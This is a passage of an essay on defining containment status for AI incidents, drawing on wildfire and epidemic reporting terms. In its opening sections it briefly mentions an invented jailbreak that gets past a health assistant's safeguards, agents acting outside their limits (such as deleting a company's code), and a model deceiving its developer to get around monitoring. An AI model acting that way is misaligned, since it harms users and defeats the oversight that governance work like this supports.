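# Containment status for AI incidents: what "contained", "controlled" and "resolved" could mean

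## Status, severity and cause in an incident report

The status of an incident is a statement of how far people have brought it to a stop at a given time. Wildfire services, epidemic responders and cybersecurity teams all issue such statements, in words like "contained", "controlled" and "resolved", and each field has tests for when a responder may use them. Companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems use the same words about their own failures, usually without a definition. Here is an invented notice of that sort:

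> 14 May. Some users found a wording that made our health assistant give dosing advice it is built to refuse. A number of people acted on the advice. The issue has been contained.

The last sentence may mean only that the company switched the assistant off for the afternoon. A user might take it to mean that the assistant is safe to open again, or that the company has already written to everyone who got bad advice. A regulator might take it to mean that the harm has stopped, that engineers have repaired the fault, or that the company knows how many people the advice reached and expects it to reach no more. Another AI company mostly wants to know whether the wording still works, and on whose models. Its staff could read "contained" as a sign that the wording never got out, and so not try it on their own product.

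Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term. One company could therefore enter the day it fixed the system, while another could enter the day the harm stopped.

Readers also can't tell from the word what anyone did. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says an AI provider may need to respond to an incident by retraining the model, cutting off access to it, going back to an earlier version known to be safe, or restricting what an agent can do. A business that only runs another company's model may have to disable the affected application or work with the provider. These steps leave different problems unsolved. If the health company cuts off the accounts of the people who found the wording, the wording still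 works for everybody else. If it goes back to an earlier version of the model, the wording may stop working, but some people have already taken the wrong dose.

### Four questions that reports run together

The notice covers what happened, its severity, its cause and its status. It reports that users obtained dosing advice. It gives only a vague indication of severity, which is how much harm an incident has done or could do, because "a number of people" could be four or four thousand. It gives part of the cause, the wording that the safeguards missed, but doesn't explain why they missed it. It describes the status with a single verb, which it doesn't define.

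A regulator can already choose from existing vocabularies for severity and cause. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published a common form for reporting AI incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form grades severity as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. It separately lists how the AI system relates to the event, with entries such as direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the main classification schemes for AI incidents and made the same division, between schemes that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify what harm it did. How far anyone has stopped the incident is separate from both its cause and its harm.

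Two hypothetical cases show why an incident report should record containment status separately from severity. In the first, a hospital tries out a triage system in a single ward. The system ranks a patient as low priority, the patient dies, and staff shut the system down within the hour. The harm to the patient could not be more severe, but the incident is contained because the system is off and no other hospital has a copy. In the second, a shopping chatbot starts quoting a refund policy that does not exist. Each customer loses only a few pounds, but the harm is spreading because the chatbot runs on nine hundred shop websites and more shops install it every day. A ranking by severity alone would put the chatbot last, but someone with only one engineer to send should probably send them to fix the chatbot.

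Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of escalation rules against ten incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. One was similar to the chatbot case but involved worse material: the chatbot Grok generated fabricated images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On a five-level scale where 4 is severe and 5 catastrophic, they estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 and the millions of images together 4 or 5. Under the scale's quantified descriptions, however, the episode never scored above 3 in any one category of harm, which they consider a gap in the scale. A severity score from the first morning would not have shown whether more images were likely by the evening. Status and severity are therefore separate at any one moment but linked over time, because a minor harm that nobody stops can grow into a severe one.

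An incident's status also depends little on whether its cause is known. An operator can switch a product off in minutes but take months to learn why it failed. Engineers may also understand a fault completely while copies of the model keep running on computers they cannot reach.

Stopping an incident also has stages. To judge whether harm is reversible, Gomez and colleagues consider four in order: containment, restoring control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring the state of society. The health company could achieve containment by shutting a system off and still be far from restoring the state of society.

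### Incident command

Emergency services have a settled arrangement for who answers these questions and who acts on the answers. In the United States it is the Incident Command System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes as a standardized, on-scene way of managing any hazard. FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* traces the national system around it to a California firefighting programme of the 1970s and gives a "shared vocabulary" as part of its purpose. FEMA's *Incident Commander* explains that one person, the Incident Commander, normally has overall responsibility and sets the objectives, though agencies with overlapping powers can also share command. The commander's staff send out a status report, typically once a day or once per shift, on a form called the ICS-209. Its readers are often far from the fire. They include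 coordinating groups, which use it to rank incidents and allocate scarce crews, and the local agencies and elected officials who may have to order or lift an evacuation. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Incident Status Summary (ICS 209)* describes the form as a "snapshot in time" and gives evacuations their own check boxes, from planning through to people's return. The center's user guide to the form shows that cause, damage and percent contained also have separate boxes.

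A status on that form therefore moves people and equipment. If a commander overstates it, the crews may go to another fire.

AI incidents have no settled equivalent of the commander. The developer or the business running the system usually writes the notice, and may see only part of the event. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident can be scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and developers who have built on the model, with nobody able to see them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A notice can therefore give only the known scope of an incident, meaning the systems, people, accounts or model copies it is known to have reached, and the status can be no more reliable than that knowledge.

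### What counts as an AI incident

In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did, but some definitions exclude near misses. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the OECD's narrower definition, which requires actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It classes a near miss as a "hazard". The European Union's AI Act also bases its term "serious incident" on harm that has occurred, as does *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies disclose about them.

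Other definitions of an incident include near misses. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), written for a public archive of such events, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event". Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include near misses, and add that no consensus definition had emerged as of July 2025. California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, falls in between. Most of its categories require harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

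A definition that requires harm excludes events that responders stop before they cause any. Even the more inclusive database omits some of these. Atherton and McGregor count a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power as near harm, because the intervention came from outside the system. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not qualify. This rule is sensible for an archive of harm, but it makes a collection of AI incidents a poor source of examples of prompt containment. The broad definition is better suited to questions of status, because a status is most useful while there is still harm to prevent.

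Definitions must also specify where one incident ends and the next begins. *Whose Risks Count?* treats one harmful event or continuous episode as a single incident, which includes any later lawsuits, fines and recalls. Atherton and McGregor have a further category, the "variant", for a distinct event in which the same system does similar harm for similar reasons. Suppose the health company declares its incident resolved in May and the assistant gives the same bad advice in July. If July counts as a new incident, the May one stays resolved on the company's record. If July counts as part of the same incident, somebody has to reopen it and move its status back to a worse level. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

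Some harms have no clear start or point of resolution. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm from talking to chatbots, which they call a standing condition. According to OpenAI figures they quote, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Calling such a harm "contained" would mean very little. Gomez and colleagues propose watching instead for an abnormal change in its rate, severity or distribution, much as banks escalate fraud losses only when these exceed a set tolerance.

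### Four kinds of incident

Among events that do have a beginning and might have an end, four kinds raise different problems of status.

A faulty deployed product is a system in ordinary use that does something harmful that its makers did not intend. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a legal drafting tool that makes up an authority, which then goes into a court filing.

The invented notice describes a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, so the wording that got dosing advice from the model would also get much else that the safeguards are meant to block. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones.

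In misuse, people use an AI system for a harmful purpose, and the system may work as designed. Wei and Heim cite a financial scam that used general-purpose AI to take $25.6 million.

The remaining kind involves agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or editing files. An agent may act outside the limits its operators set. Wei and Heim's list of harms includes the accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

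These kinds overlap. A fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam letters has produced both a jailbreak and a case of misuse. The two can have different statuses on the same day, because the developer may block the prompt while the fraudster is still sending letters already written. They also differ in who needs protecting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, separates safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. A jailbreak can be a failure of both, since the attacker gets past the system's defences and a third person may then be harmed.

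This affects what a notice can include. Wei and Heim warn that publishing details of a security weakness carries risks, whereas people need the details of a safety hazard to learn from it. A company facing a jailbreak that still works has a good reason to keep its notice short, but less reason to leave "contained" undefined, since a definition would give an attacker little help.

For any of the four, much depends on who holds the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for everyone. If the model is open-weight, its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot withdraw those copies or apply later fixes to them.

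### Two senses of "containment"

In much writing on AI safety, "containment" already means keeping a model inside a restricted environment, often called a sandbox, where it cannot reach the internet or other systems. People set this up in advance, and it can hold for years without an incident. In emergency work, responders achieve containment after an incident has begun. It means that a barrier surrounds the problem and responders expect the barrier to stop further spread, though the problem may continue inside.

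*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the incident sense to AI. It defines containment as the steps needed to arrest an ongoing incident in which people have lost control of an AI system. The system may still exist at that stage, since "survival in a contained state is permissible", and a later step removes its capacity to operate freely. Fire crews use the word similarly for a fire that is still burning inside its control line.

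If "containment" refers to both the sandbox around an AI agent and the status of an incident, an engineer could truthfully write that containment failed on Monday and that the incident was contained by Tuesday. "Isolation" is a plainer name for the sandbox and leaves "containment" for the incident. The engineer could then write that isolation failed on Monday, an agent reached systems it had no permission to use, and responders had contained the incident by Tuesday.

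## Contained, controlled and out: the wildfire terms

Fire crews take their meaning of "contained" from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), through which American firefighting agencies agree on common standards. Its glossary defines "contained" and "controlled", and the group also has a test for recording when a fire is out.

### What each word requires

A fire is contained when crews have completed a control line around it and around any associated spot fires, and the line "can reasonably be expected to stop the fire's spread". A control line is a strip with nothing left on it to burn. Crews dig or bulldoze it down to mineral soil, or use an existing barrier such as a road, a lake or burned ground. A spot fire starts when the wind carries an ember ahead of the main fire.

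This definition requires a complete line, which a supervisor can check by walking it, and a prediction that the line will stop the fire. The prediction is a judgement, and the glossary doesn't specify what weather it should allow for or how long it should remain valid. A fire can meet the definition while whole stands of trees are still burning inside the line.

"Controlled" requires the same completed line plus further work. Crews must also run line around any unburned islands inside the fire that they mean to save, burn off the fuel left between the line and the fire, and cool every hot spot that immediately threatens the line, until the lines "can reasonably be expected to hold under the foreseeable conditions". This is still a prediction, but it is harder to make honestly because the foreseeable conditions include a forecast windstorm, even if today is calm. The US Forest Service gives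 the public a more concrete definition, quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Contained, extinguished and mopping up*. It requires crews to have put out flames and smouldering material and removed unburnt fuel to about 300 feet inside the line, though the middle of a big fire could be much further in.

NWCG gives the test for "out" in a separate entry, *fire out time*. A fire is out when "all observable combustion has ceased or there is no risk" that it will become active again and need more work. Suppression and monitoring must also have finished, including mop-up, the slow job of finding and putting out whatever is still hot. Repairs to the land may continue.

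Read literally, the "or" in that definition lets an officer call a fire out when nobody can see anything burning, even if an ember is still alive deep in a root. The alternative, no risk at all, is close to impossible to establish on a hillside. NWCG sets no intermediate standard, such as a waiting period of a certain number of days without smoke. It defines an active fire as any fire that nobody has called "out", so a fire that is 100% contained is still officially active.

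Even published explanations of these terms can mix them up. The Dayton article says that a fully contained fire isn't necessarily extinguished "but that it's controlled", then quotes the Forest Service's explanation that control takes further work. A reader could reasonably conclude that 100% contained means the line is secure, though surveys would be needed to show how the wider public understands the labels.

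In practice, the managers running operations on the fire make this judgement, although the glossary doesn't specify who should. Sean Triplett, a specialist at the National Interagency Fire Center, said in Popular Science's *What it really means for a wildfire to be ‘contained’* (2022) that a stretch of line generally counts toward containment only once those managers are comfortable that the fire won't jump it. Sometimes they want no detectable heat within 100 or 300 feet of the line, or further. Crews check for heat by walking into the ash and feeling it with their hands.

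### How percent contained works

A large fire can stay partly contained for weeks, so responders report how much of it is contained as a percentage. For a fire they are trying to put out completely, this is usually the percentage of the length of the fire's edge that is contained.

Suppose a fire's perimeter is 40 miles and crews are holding 26 of them. The fire is 65% contained (26 ÷ 40). Overnight it spreads through the uncontained side, and the perimeter grows to 52 miles. The crews are still holding all 26 miles, but the morning report lists the fire as 50% contained (26 ÷ 52).

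A failed line could also produce the same figure. If the perimeter had stayed at 40 miles and the fire had broken through 6 miles of line, crews would be holding 20 miles out of 40, which is again 50%. The commander would have only 20 miles of open edge to close, rather than the 26 left when the fire grew and the line held, but would have some reason to worry about the rest of the line.

The measurements come from the crews. Triplett told Popular Science that firefighters report their progress to the command post, where mappers add each stretch of containment line as crews build, inspect or strengthen it. Since about 2014 crews have recorded this on smartphones, though someone may have to travel to find a signal before the map updates. Infrared sensors on aircraft and drones detect spot fires and smouldering ground. Triplett would rather not have a percentage in the first hours of a fast-moving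 fire, because nobody yet understands what the fire is doing.

The number then goes onto the ICS-209. According to the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) user guide, the incident management team's planning chief or situation unit leader prepares the form, or the local dispatch centre or fire manager does if there is no team. National rules require the form when a fire passes 100 acres in timber or 300 in grass, or when a national team takes it on. The preparer types the percentage into Block 8a or sets it with a slider.

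Block 8b records the share of the perimeter that the team intends to contain. The software fixes this at 100% under full suppression, but otherwise it can be lower. In one of the guide's examples, managers plan line around 90% of a fire and leave the other 10% alone because it lies in a wilderness area. Crews have built a quarter of the planned line, and it is holding. The team enters 90% in Block 8b and 25% in Block 8a.

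That 25% is the share of the plan that crews have completed. The fire's perimeter is 40 miles and the plan covers 36 of them. Crews have built 9 miles, which is 22.5% of the actual edge. The gap between the two percentages grows as the work goes on. When crews finish all 36 miles, Block 8a will show 100%, even though they will have done no work on the 4 miles the plan leaves out.

For fires that managers are not trying to put out entirely, NIFC defines the percentage as progress towards the incident's objectives. In point protection, for example, crews defend particular assets without trying to halt the fire's spread. Under this definition, a team that has done everything it set out to do for a group of cabins could enter 100% while the fire keeps spreading. *Understanding the IMSR* (2026), the National Interagency Coordination Center's guide to its daily national fire report, explains that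 "Ctn" beside a percentage identifies a full-suppression fire, so a careful reader can usually spot the other cases. A television caption that shows only the number omits this information.

The strategy names in NIFC's guide predate *Federal Wildland Fire Terminology and Systems/Tools Alignment Requirements* (Wilcox, 2026). That memorandum updated the terms for how federal agencies respond to wildfires and the strategies they use, and required matching changes in the reporting systems.

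### What the percentage leaves out

The containment percentage doesn't show which parts of a fire's edge are contained. On 10 June 2022 the Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon fire in New Mexico was not fully contained, but a map in Popular Science showed containment line along its eastern edge, where more people lived. A fire with the same percentage but no line on the side facing a town would be much more dangerous to residents. As Triplett pointed out, a fire can also be 50% contained and pose no immediate threat to the public.

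The containment percentage also leaves out a fire's size and behaviour. The National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group sets priorities between fires when crews and aircraft are scarce. The notes from its meeting on 23 April 2026, NMAC (2026), list three southern fires as 50% contained. The smallest, Gun Range, covered 129 acres and was burning moderately. The largest, Milemarker 45, covered 9,200 acres of brush and swamp and was burning actively. Sand Drain, at 56 acres with minimal fire behaviour, was 75% contained. Someone who saw only the percentages would have had no reason to treat Milemarker 45 differently from Gun Range.

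The containment percentage doesn't depend on what happens inside the fire. A fire can stay 100% contained while its middle burns hot for another month, and putting out every flame in the interior wouldn't raise the figure. Most of what the percentage leaves out appears elsewhere on the ICS-209, in boxes for fire behaviour, threats and expected spread, but the percentage is the part most widely reported.

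### The 2026 memo on containment

Firefighters have argued for years about whether the containment percentage still measures anything. Wildfire Today, a specialist news site, complained that the figure had once meant the share of the perimeter with fireline around it, but had become a "nebulous, subjective, judgement call". The site argued that commanders were not counting line until they had mopped it up and expected it to hold, so they were really reporting how much of the fire was controlled. It wanted to return to the original definition, under which a fire with a 10,000-foot perimeter and 8,000 feet of completed line is 80% contained, regardless of how confident commanders are that the line will hold.

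In a memo issued on 30 April 2026, NMAC also found the existing practice misleading. If a team counts only line that crews have dug and mopped up, a fire that has stopped spreading can show a low containment percentage for days, and people living near it may reasonably think it is still spreading. NMAC's remedy, which it had discussed the week before as "dynamic containment", is nearly the opposite of Wildfire Today's. It bases the percentage on where the fire is expected to stop, whether or not anyone has built anything there.

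In the memo's example, a fire has burned down to a creek and may have nowhere further to go on that side, so the creek can count as containment even though no crew has dug a line beside it. Counting the creek this way means the containment percentage has to be able to fall. If the wind changes and managers no longer trust the creek, they should lower the percentage in the same shift rather than wait for the fire to cross.

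Invented figures for the 40-mile fire show how much this can matter. A creek runs along 8 miles of its edge, and crews have finished 16 miles of line. NIFC's older guide leaves natural barriers out of the line to be built, so a team following its method would plan 32 miles of line and enter 80% in Block 8b and 50% (16 of 32 miles) in Block 8a. Counting the creek gives 60% (24 of 40 miles). If the forecast then includes a dry wind that could throw embers over the water, the creek no longer counts and the figure falls to 40% (16 of 40 miles), even though the fire and the finished line haven't changed.

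Wildfire Today would presumably see this as more of the same problem, since two competent managers could disagree about the creek and an outsider couldn't settle it by measuring. But the old calculation would count a finished line that nobody expects to hold through the afternoon. NWCG's definition has always required both the line and the expectation that it will hold, so the memo is more faithful to it on that point. The memo's same-shift rule also gives readers some protection against an optimistic figure that never gets corrected. However, the memo's figure can't be checked afterwards against a physical measurement. A team could keep that check by also reporting the miles of line it has built. An earlier version of the ICS-209 had a box for a similar figure, the amount of line still to build.

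The memo keeps the stricter definition of "controlled". A creek may count toward today's containment percentage, but before a commander can call the fire controlled, the hot spots near the line must be cooled and the line must be fit for foreseeable conditions. This seems right, because if "contained" can rise and fall with the weather, people need another term that doesn't.

A team that reports a high percent contained may also lose resources. *ICS-209 Tips*, an older guidance sheet, told teams to be as accurate as possible about the figure because coordinators used it as a weighting factor in ranking fires. It added that the expected containment date helped coordinators look for crews to release. A commander who suspects a windy week is coming and wants to keep the helicopters therefore has a motive to report a lower number. NMAC apparently saw this problem, since at the April meeting it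 wanted the new guidance to "communicate the lack of correlation" between containment level and priority for resources.

Crews may not believe this. Later the same year, NMAC's *Limiting Suppression Repair Work* (2026) announced that the group intended to take back management teams and firefighters once fires had stopped expanding, reached high containment levels or moved mainly to repair work, among other conditions. That may be sensible in a season with too few crews, but it means a high containment percentage can still be one reason to withdraw people from a fire.

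Containment status also affects how much attention a fire gets. According to NICC, a large fire gets a written paragraph in the national report until it is 100% contained, then stays in the table for one day before dropping out. Staff may remove a fire earlier, typically at 90% or more, if it has fewer than 100 people on it and no national team. NIFC asks for a daily ICS-209 on full-suppression fires only until containment, and the report announcing containment is usually marked "Final". A team can file again if the fire revives, and can mark a second report "Final". But routine reporting ends at "contained", when the fire is still active by NWCG's definition and nobody has yet judged it controlled or out.

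### The Canadian and Australian stages

Canadian agencies describe a fire's stage of control as out of control, being held, under control, or out. In the Canadian Interagency Forest Fire Centre's definitions, a fire is out of control when it responds little or not at all to suppression and its edge is still spreading. It is being held when crews, with the resources now committed, have done enough that it probably won't spread past its existing or planned boundaries in the current and forecast weather. It is under control when they have done enough to ensure it won't spread further, and out when they have extinguished it.

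"Being held" is the most useful of these terms. It covers roughly the same period as the American "contained", but it depends on the current crews and the forecast, which the American definition doesn't mention. If half the crews leave for another fire or the forecast worsens, the label is no longer justified and someone should review it. The present tense also helps, though this is a matter of taste, because it suggests that the fire could still escape.

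In Australia, where the states run their own fire services, the New South Wales Rural Fire Service uses three stages: out of control, being controlled and under control. A fire is out of control while it is spreading on one or more fronts without effective containment strategies around the whole perimeter. It is "being controlled" when effective strategies are in operation or planned for the entire perimeter. This is a weaker claim than the American "contained", since a fire could qualify while part of its line is only planned. A fire is "under control" when it needs only patrols and a major re-ignition is unlikely.

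That last test comes closest to addressing the danger that remains after a fire stops spreading. It allows for the possibility that the fire could start again, and someone patrols in case it does. The service also publishes a separate alert level showing how much danger residents are in, so a fire can be out of control in empty country and still carry only the lowest alert.

A percentage gives readers a sense of progress that neither country's stages do. A fire could be listed as "out of control" for three weeks while crews closed off most of its edge. The advantage of stages is that readers don't have to judge whether "60% contained" is good news.

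### Lahaina, August 2023

On the morning of 8 August 2023, a broken power line set fire to grass beside a road above Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) gives the timeline in *Fire Scene Examination* (2024). A resident called 911 at 6:34, and the Maui Fire Department had a crew on the flames by 6:43. A contractor brought a bulldozer and a water tanker. A battalion chief reported the fire 90% contained at 8:20, and it was reported 100% contained at 8:52.

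Crews stayed for almost five and a half hours after that. They had hydrants close by and used water freely, while the bulldozer improved a firebreak along the eastern edge. At 14:18 the last unit left, and Engine 3 confirmed to dispatch that the fire was extinguished. A fire department vehicle drove past at 14:30 and reported no visible smoke or flames. A resident's video from 14:40 shows no smoke. Another unit passed at 14:48 and had nothing to report.

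At 14:52 someone called 911 about a brush fire. Eight minutes later the first engine found a patch about 20 by 100 feet burning in a gully and moving quickly west. By 15:22 the fire had jumped the Lahaina bypass. It destroyed much of the town, and ABC News' *Things to know about the investigations into the deadly wildfire* (2024) reports 102 deaths.

ATF concluded that the afternoon fire was a rekindling of the morning one, because it began at or very near the morning's containment line. According to the investigators, either an ember landed in the gully unnoticed or the suppression work accidentally pushed smouldering material into it. Firefighters had seen no burning in the gully that morning. The investigators didn't examine the ground until ten days later, after residents and private investigators had been through it, so they may never be able to tell which happened.

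On either account, the fire had probably crossed the line before anyone left. NWCG's definition requires a line around the fire and its spot fires, and an ember smouldering outside the line can start a new spot fire. The 100% figure therefore covered only the edge that people knew about. A longer search of the ground just outside the line might have helped, but better arithmetic or a stricter term would not have.

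The crews checked more than the word "contained" requires. Michigan Public (2024) quotes Jeffrey Giesea, Maui's assistant fire chief, as saying that firefighters went "above and beyond their due diligence" before leaving. Jonathan Blais, who runs ATF's Seattle division, also believed they had done everything possible. The weak step came after containment. ATF's timeline goes from "100% contained" to "extinguished" without anyone reporting the fire controlled, which would have meant judging whether the line would hold under foreseeable conditions. Those conditions were already public, since the National Weather Service had warned before dawn of gusts to 60 miles an hour and critical fire weather. It repeated the wind alert at 9:26, about half an hour after the fire reached 100% containment.

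At 14:18, the crews had evidence for the easier half of the "out" test, that nobody could see anything burning. Each drive past added a little more evidence of the same kind, but none of it helped much in telling whether something was still hot under the surface. The next 911 call came 34 minutes after they left.

The department now treats the two fires as a single fire in two phases, as Fire Chief Brad Ventura describes it in Maui Now's *Lahaina wildfire ruled ‘accidental,’ caused by downed power line*. The morning incident should therefore have been reopened, and it should not remain on record as a success separate from the disaster that followed.

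### The Lachman and Palisades fires, January 2025

The Lachman fire began just after midnight on 1 January 2025, in the hills above the Pacific Palisades district of Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Fire Department's after-action review, LAFD (2025), it spread quickly over three or four acres of dense brush in light winds. Hand crews cut a fire line and firefighters on foot laid hose. They had stopped its forward progress by about 3:38 and contained it with hose lines by about 4:51. Crews then patrolled until the last company left at 16:41.

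Nearly six days later, at 10:29 on 7 January, a resident called 911 about a huge fire behind the hill. Another caller told the captain at the local fire station that the Lachman fire had started up again. Federal investigators later found that the caller was right. The fire that followed killed 12 people, burned 23,400 acres and destroyed more than 6,800 structures, according to Firehouse's *Los Angeles Firefighters Didn't Use TIC to Confirm Jan. 1 Wildfire was Out*. The investigators called it a "holdover fire", one that lies dormant for a long time. This one had survived among the roots of dense vegetation.

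Accounts differ on what crews checked before leaving and when they left. Firehouse's *Los Angeles Fire Officials Knew of Complaints about Lachman Fire Mop-up* reports that a battalion chief told firefighters to pack up their hoses and leave on 2 January, although they complained that the ground was still smoking in places and that rocks were hot to the touch. That account relies on a source who had been briefed on the matter. It seems to conflict with the department's review, which says the last company left on 1 January. Crews may have gone back for the hoses, but the review doesn't mention it.

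In its first defence, a statement on 9 October, LAFD (2025) blamed an "undetectable holdover fire under extraordinary wind conditions" and denied that it was a rekindle or the result of failed suppression. It argued that smouldering roots can lie too deep for infrared imaging to find. That is a fair point about chaparral, the dense scrub of those hills, but by Firehouse's account the crews hadn't used thermal cameras to confirm that the fire was out, so the department had little basis for calling it undetectable. And if the ground really was smoking on 2 January, people could see the fire, so it failed even the easy half of NWCG's test.

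The distinction between a rekindle and a holdover does little to excuse the department, because in both cases the first fire was never out. Butler, who fought the Palisades fire with an outside crew, told a Senate committee that holdover fires are a well-known and predictable hazard in that kind of country. If so, a department that can't detect one should keep watching the ground.

The department eventually accepted most of this view. A later chief, Moore, said in FireRescue1 that officials had "genuinely believed the fire was fully extinguished", and accepted that mop-up and verification needed to be stronger. The after-action review explains little about what went wrong because it covered only the first 72 hours of the Palisades fire. Two former chief officers told FireRescue1 that the review should also have examined the Lachman mop-up.

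In Los Angeles the dangerous wind was still several days off, whereas in Lahaina it was already blowing when the crews left. A judgement that the line would hold may have been reasonable on the afternoon of 1 January, but it became less so almost daily as the forecasts worsened. On 2 January the National Interagency Fire Center warned of above-normal fire potential in Southern California. By 4 January forecasters gave a 70% chance of strong winds, low humidity and dry vegetation together from the 7th, and on the 6th they forecast gusts of up to 80 miles an hour.

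LAFD responded to those forecasts by planning for new fires. The orders it sent on 6 January moved engines to named stations, added patrols and assigned people to watch the wildfire cameras, but didn't mention the old burn. Terry Taylor, a wildfire investigator interviewed in ABC7's *LAFD says remnants of New Year's Day blaze were 'undetectable'*, thought the department should have had firefighters checking it. A rule like NMAC's, under which a changed forecast lowers the status in the same shift, would have called for that, but only if the Lachman fire had been an open incident that someone was still responsible for. After 16:41 on New Year's Day there was no crew on the hill, and at a few acres the fire had never been large enough to require an ICS-209.

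## Under control and over: the epidemic terms

Epidemic responders use the pattern of new cases to judge whether an outbreak is still growing. They can't inspect its edge as firefighters inspect a fire line, because people can carry an infection around a city for days before they feel ill. Once new cases stop, responders wait until another is unlikely before declaring the outbreak over.

### What "under control" requires

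The usual measure is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At an R of 0.8, for example, 100 cases lead to 80, and those lead to 64. R changes as people become immune or avoid each other, and epidemiologists write Rt for its value at a particular time.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, used this measure when it advised governments on lifting COVID-19 restrictions. In its *Public health criteria to adjust public health and social measures* (2020), the key sign that an epidemic is controlled is an Rt below 1 for at least two weeks. Two weeks was the longest time between infection and symptoms (the incubation period).

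An epidemic that meets this test can still infect many more people. If R stays at 0.8, 100 cases will lead to about 400 more before the chains of infection die out, and 10,000 cases will lead to about 40,000 more. R may also be low only because schools are shut. If a government reopens them because the epidemic is controlled, R could rise back above 1. WHO therefore also asked governments to check whether hospitals could cope with a resurgence, for instance by absorbing at least 20% more COVID-19 patients, and whether officials would notice one, which meant getting new cases into their analysis within 24 hours.

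R is hard to estimate where testing is poor or cases are few, so WHO also listed rougher signs. These included a fall of at least half in new cases over three weeks, and at least 80% of cases coming from contact lists and having links to known clusters. A contact list names the people who have been near a patient, so officials can check on them and isolate anyone who falls ill.

These lists are the closest thing an epidemic has to a control line. A new patient who was already on a list has probably had little chance to infect anybody else. A patient who wasn't on a list caught the disease either from someone officials haven't found or from a known patient whose contacts they didn't fully trace. Either way, part of the outbreak is outside the line. The 80% threshold allows one new case in five to be a patient who wasn't on any list.

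### Seven classes of transmission

R shows whether an epidemic is growing but not how much disease there is. WHO had a separate scale for the amount of disease. The version in *Critical preparedness, readiness and response actions for COVID-19* (2020) has seven classes because it splits the old class of "community transmission" into four levels.

| Class | What officials have found | Risk to the general population |
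|---|---|---|
| No active cases | No new cases for at least 28 days, with robust surveillance | Near zero |
| Imported or sporadic cases | In the past 14 days, only imported or isolated cases and cases linked to them | Minimal |
| Clusters of cases | In the past 14 days, mostly cases in well-defined clusters that share a time, a place and an exposure | Low for people who avoid the clusters |
| Community transmission 1 | Few cases, but widely dispersed, many with no link to a cluster | Low |
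| Community transmission 2 | A moderate number of dispersed cases | Moderate |
| Community transmission 3 | Many cases, no longer concentrated in particular groups | High |
| Community transmission 4 | Very many dispersed cases | Very high |

The lower half of the scale depends mainly on how well officials can explain where cases came from, and the upper half on how many cases there are. Neither half depends on Rt. A city just past a severe peak could therefore be in the top class, with a very high risk to everyone in it, even if its Rt had been below 1 for a fortnight and its epidemic counted as controlled. A resident deciding whether to visit an elderly parent would need to know the class, while a hospital manager planning next month's beds would also want to know Rt.

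The first row's condition, robust surveillance, matters most for anyone borrowing the scale. WHO warned that where surveillance is not robust, a lack of identified cases "should not be interpreted as ...". A country therefore can't reach the safest class by giving up testing. The wildfire test for "out" has no such condition.

WHO also expected areas to move through the classes in both directions, and asked countries to classify the smallest administrative areas they could. A single class for a whole country would hide a bad outbreak in one province. Similarly, a national R below 1 can hide an R well above 1 in one city.

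### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health officials have another set of terms for diseases that they fight over decades. A workshop on eradication in March 1997 agreed on definitions, which the public health scientist Walter Dowdle set out afterwards. According to Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, the terms are these:

- **Control** is the reduction of a disease to "a locally acceptable level" through deliberate efforts, which have to continue. Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.
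- **Elimination of disease** means no cases of the disease in a defined area, again with continued efforts. The example is tetanus in newborn babies.
- **Elimination of infection** means that nobody in the area even catches the infection, and people still have to keep it from coming back. The examples are measles and polio.
- **Eradication** is a permanent worldwide reduction of infections to zero, after which the efforts can stop. The example is smallpox.
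- **Extinction** means that the germ no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Dowdle had no example.

Dowdle's definition of "control" differs from "controlled" in WHO's COVID-19 guidance. By Dowdle's definition, a disease that causes the same tolerable number of cases every year is under control, although its R averages about 1. An epidemic counts as controlled under the WHO guidance if it is falling from its peak, even while the number of cases is still intolerable. When a minister announces that a disease is under control, the public can't tell whether cases are low or just falling.

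The main practical difference between the terms is whether work against the disease can stop, which only eradication and extinction allow. The Communication Initiative's *Control, Elimination, Eradication and Re-emergence of Infectious Diseases* summarises an article from WHO's journal arguing that politicians and health workers have often misunderstood this. After reaching a target, they assumed the work was finished and neglected or ended their programmes, and the disease came back. The article gives the example of polio's spread from Nigeria, which began in 2003.

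### The 42-day rule and when it starts

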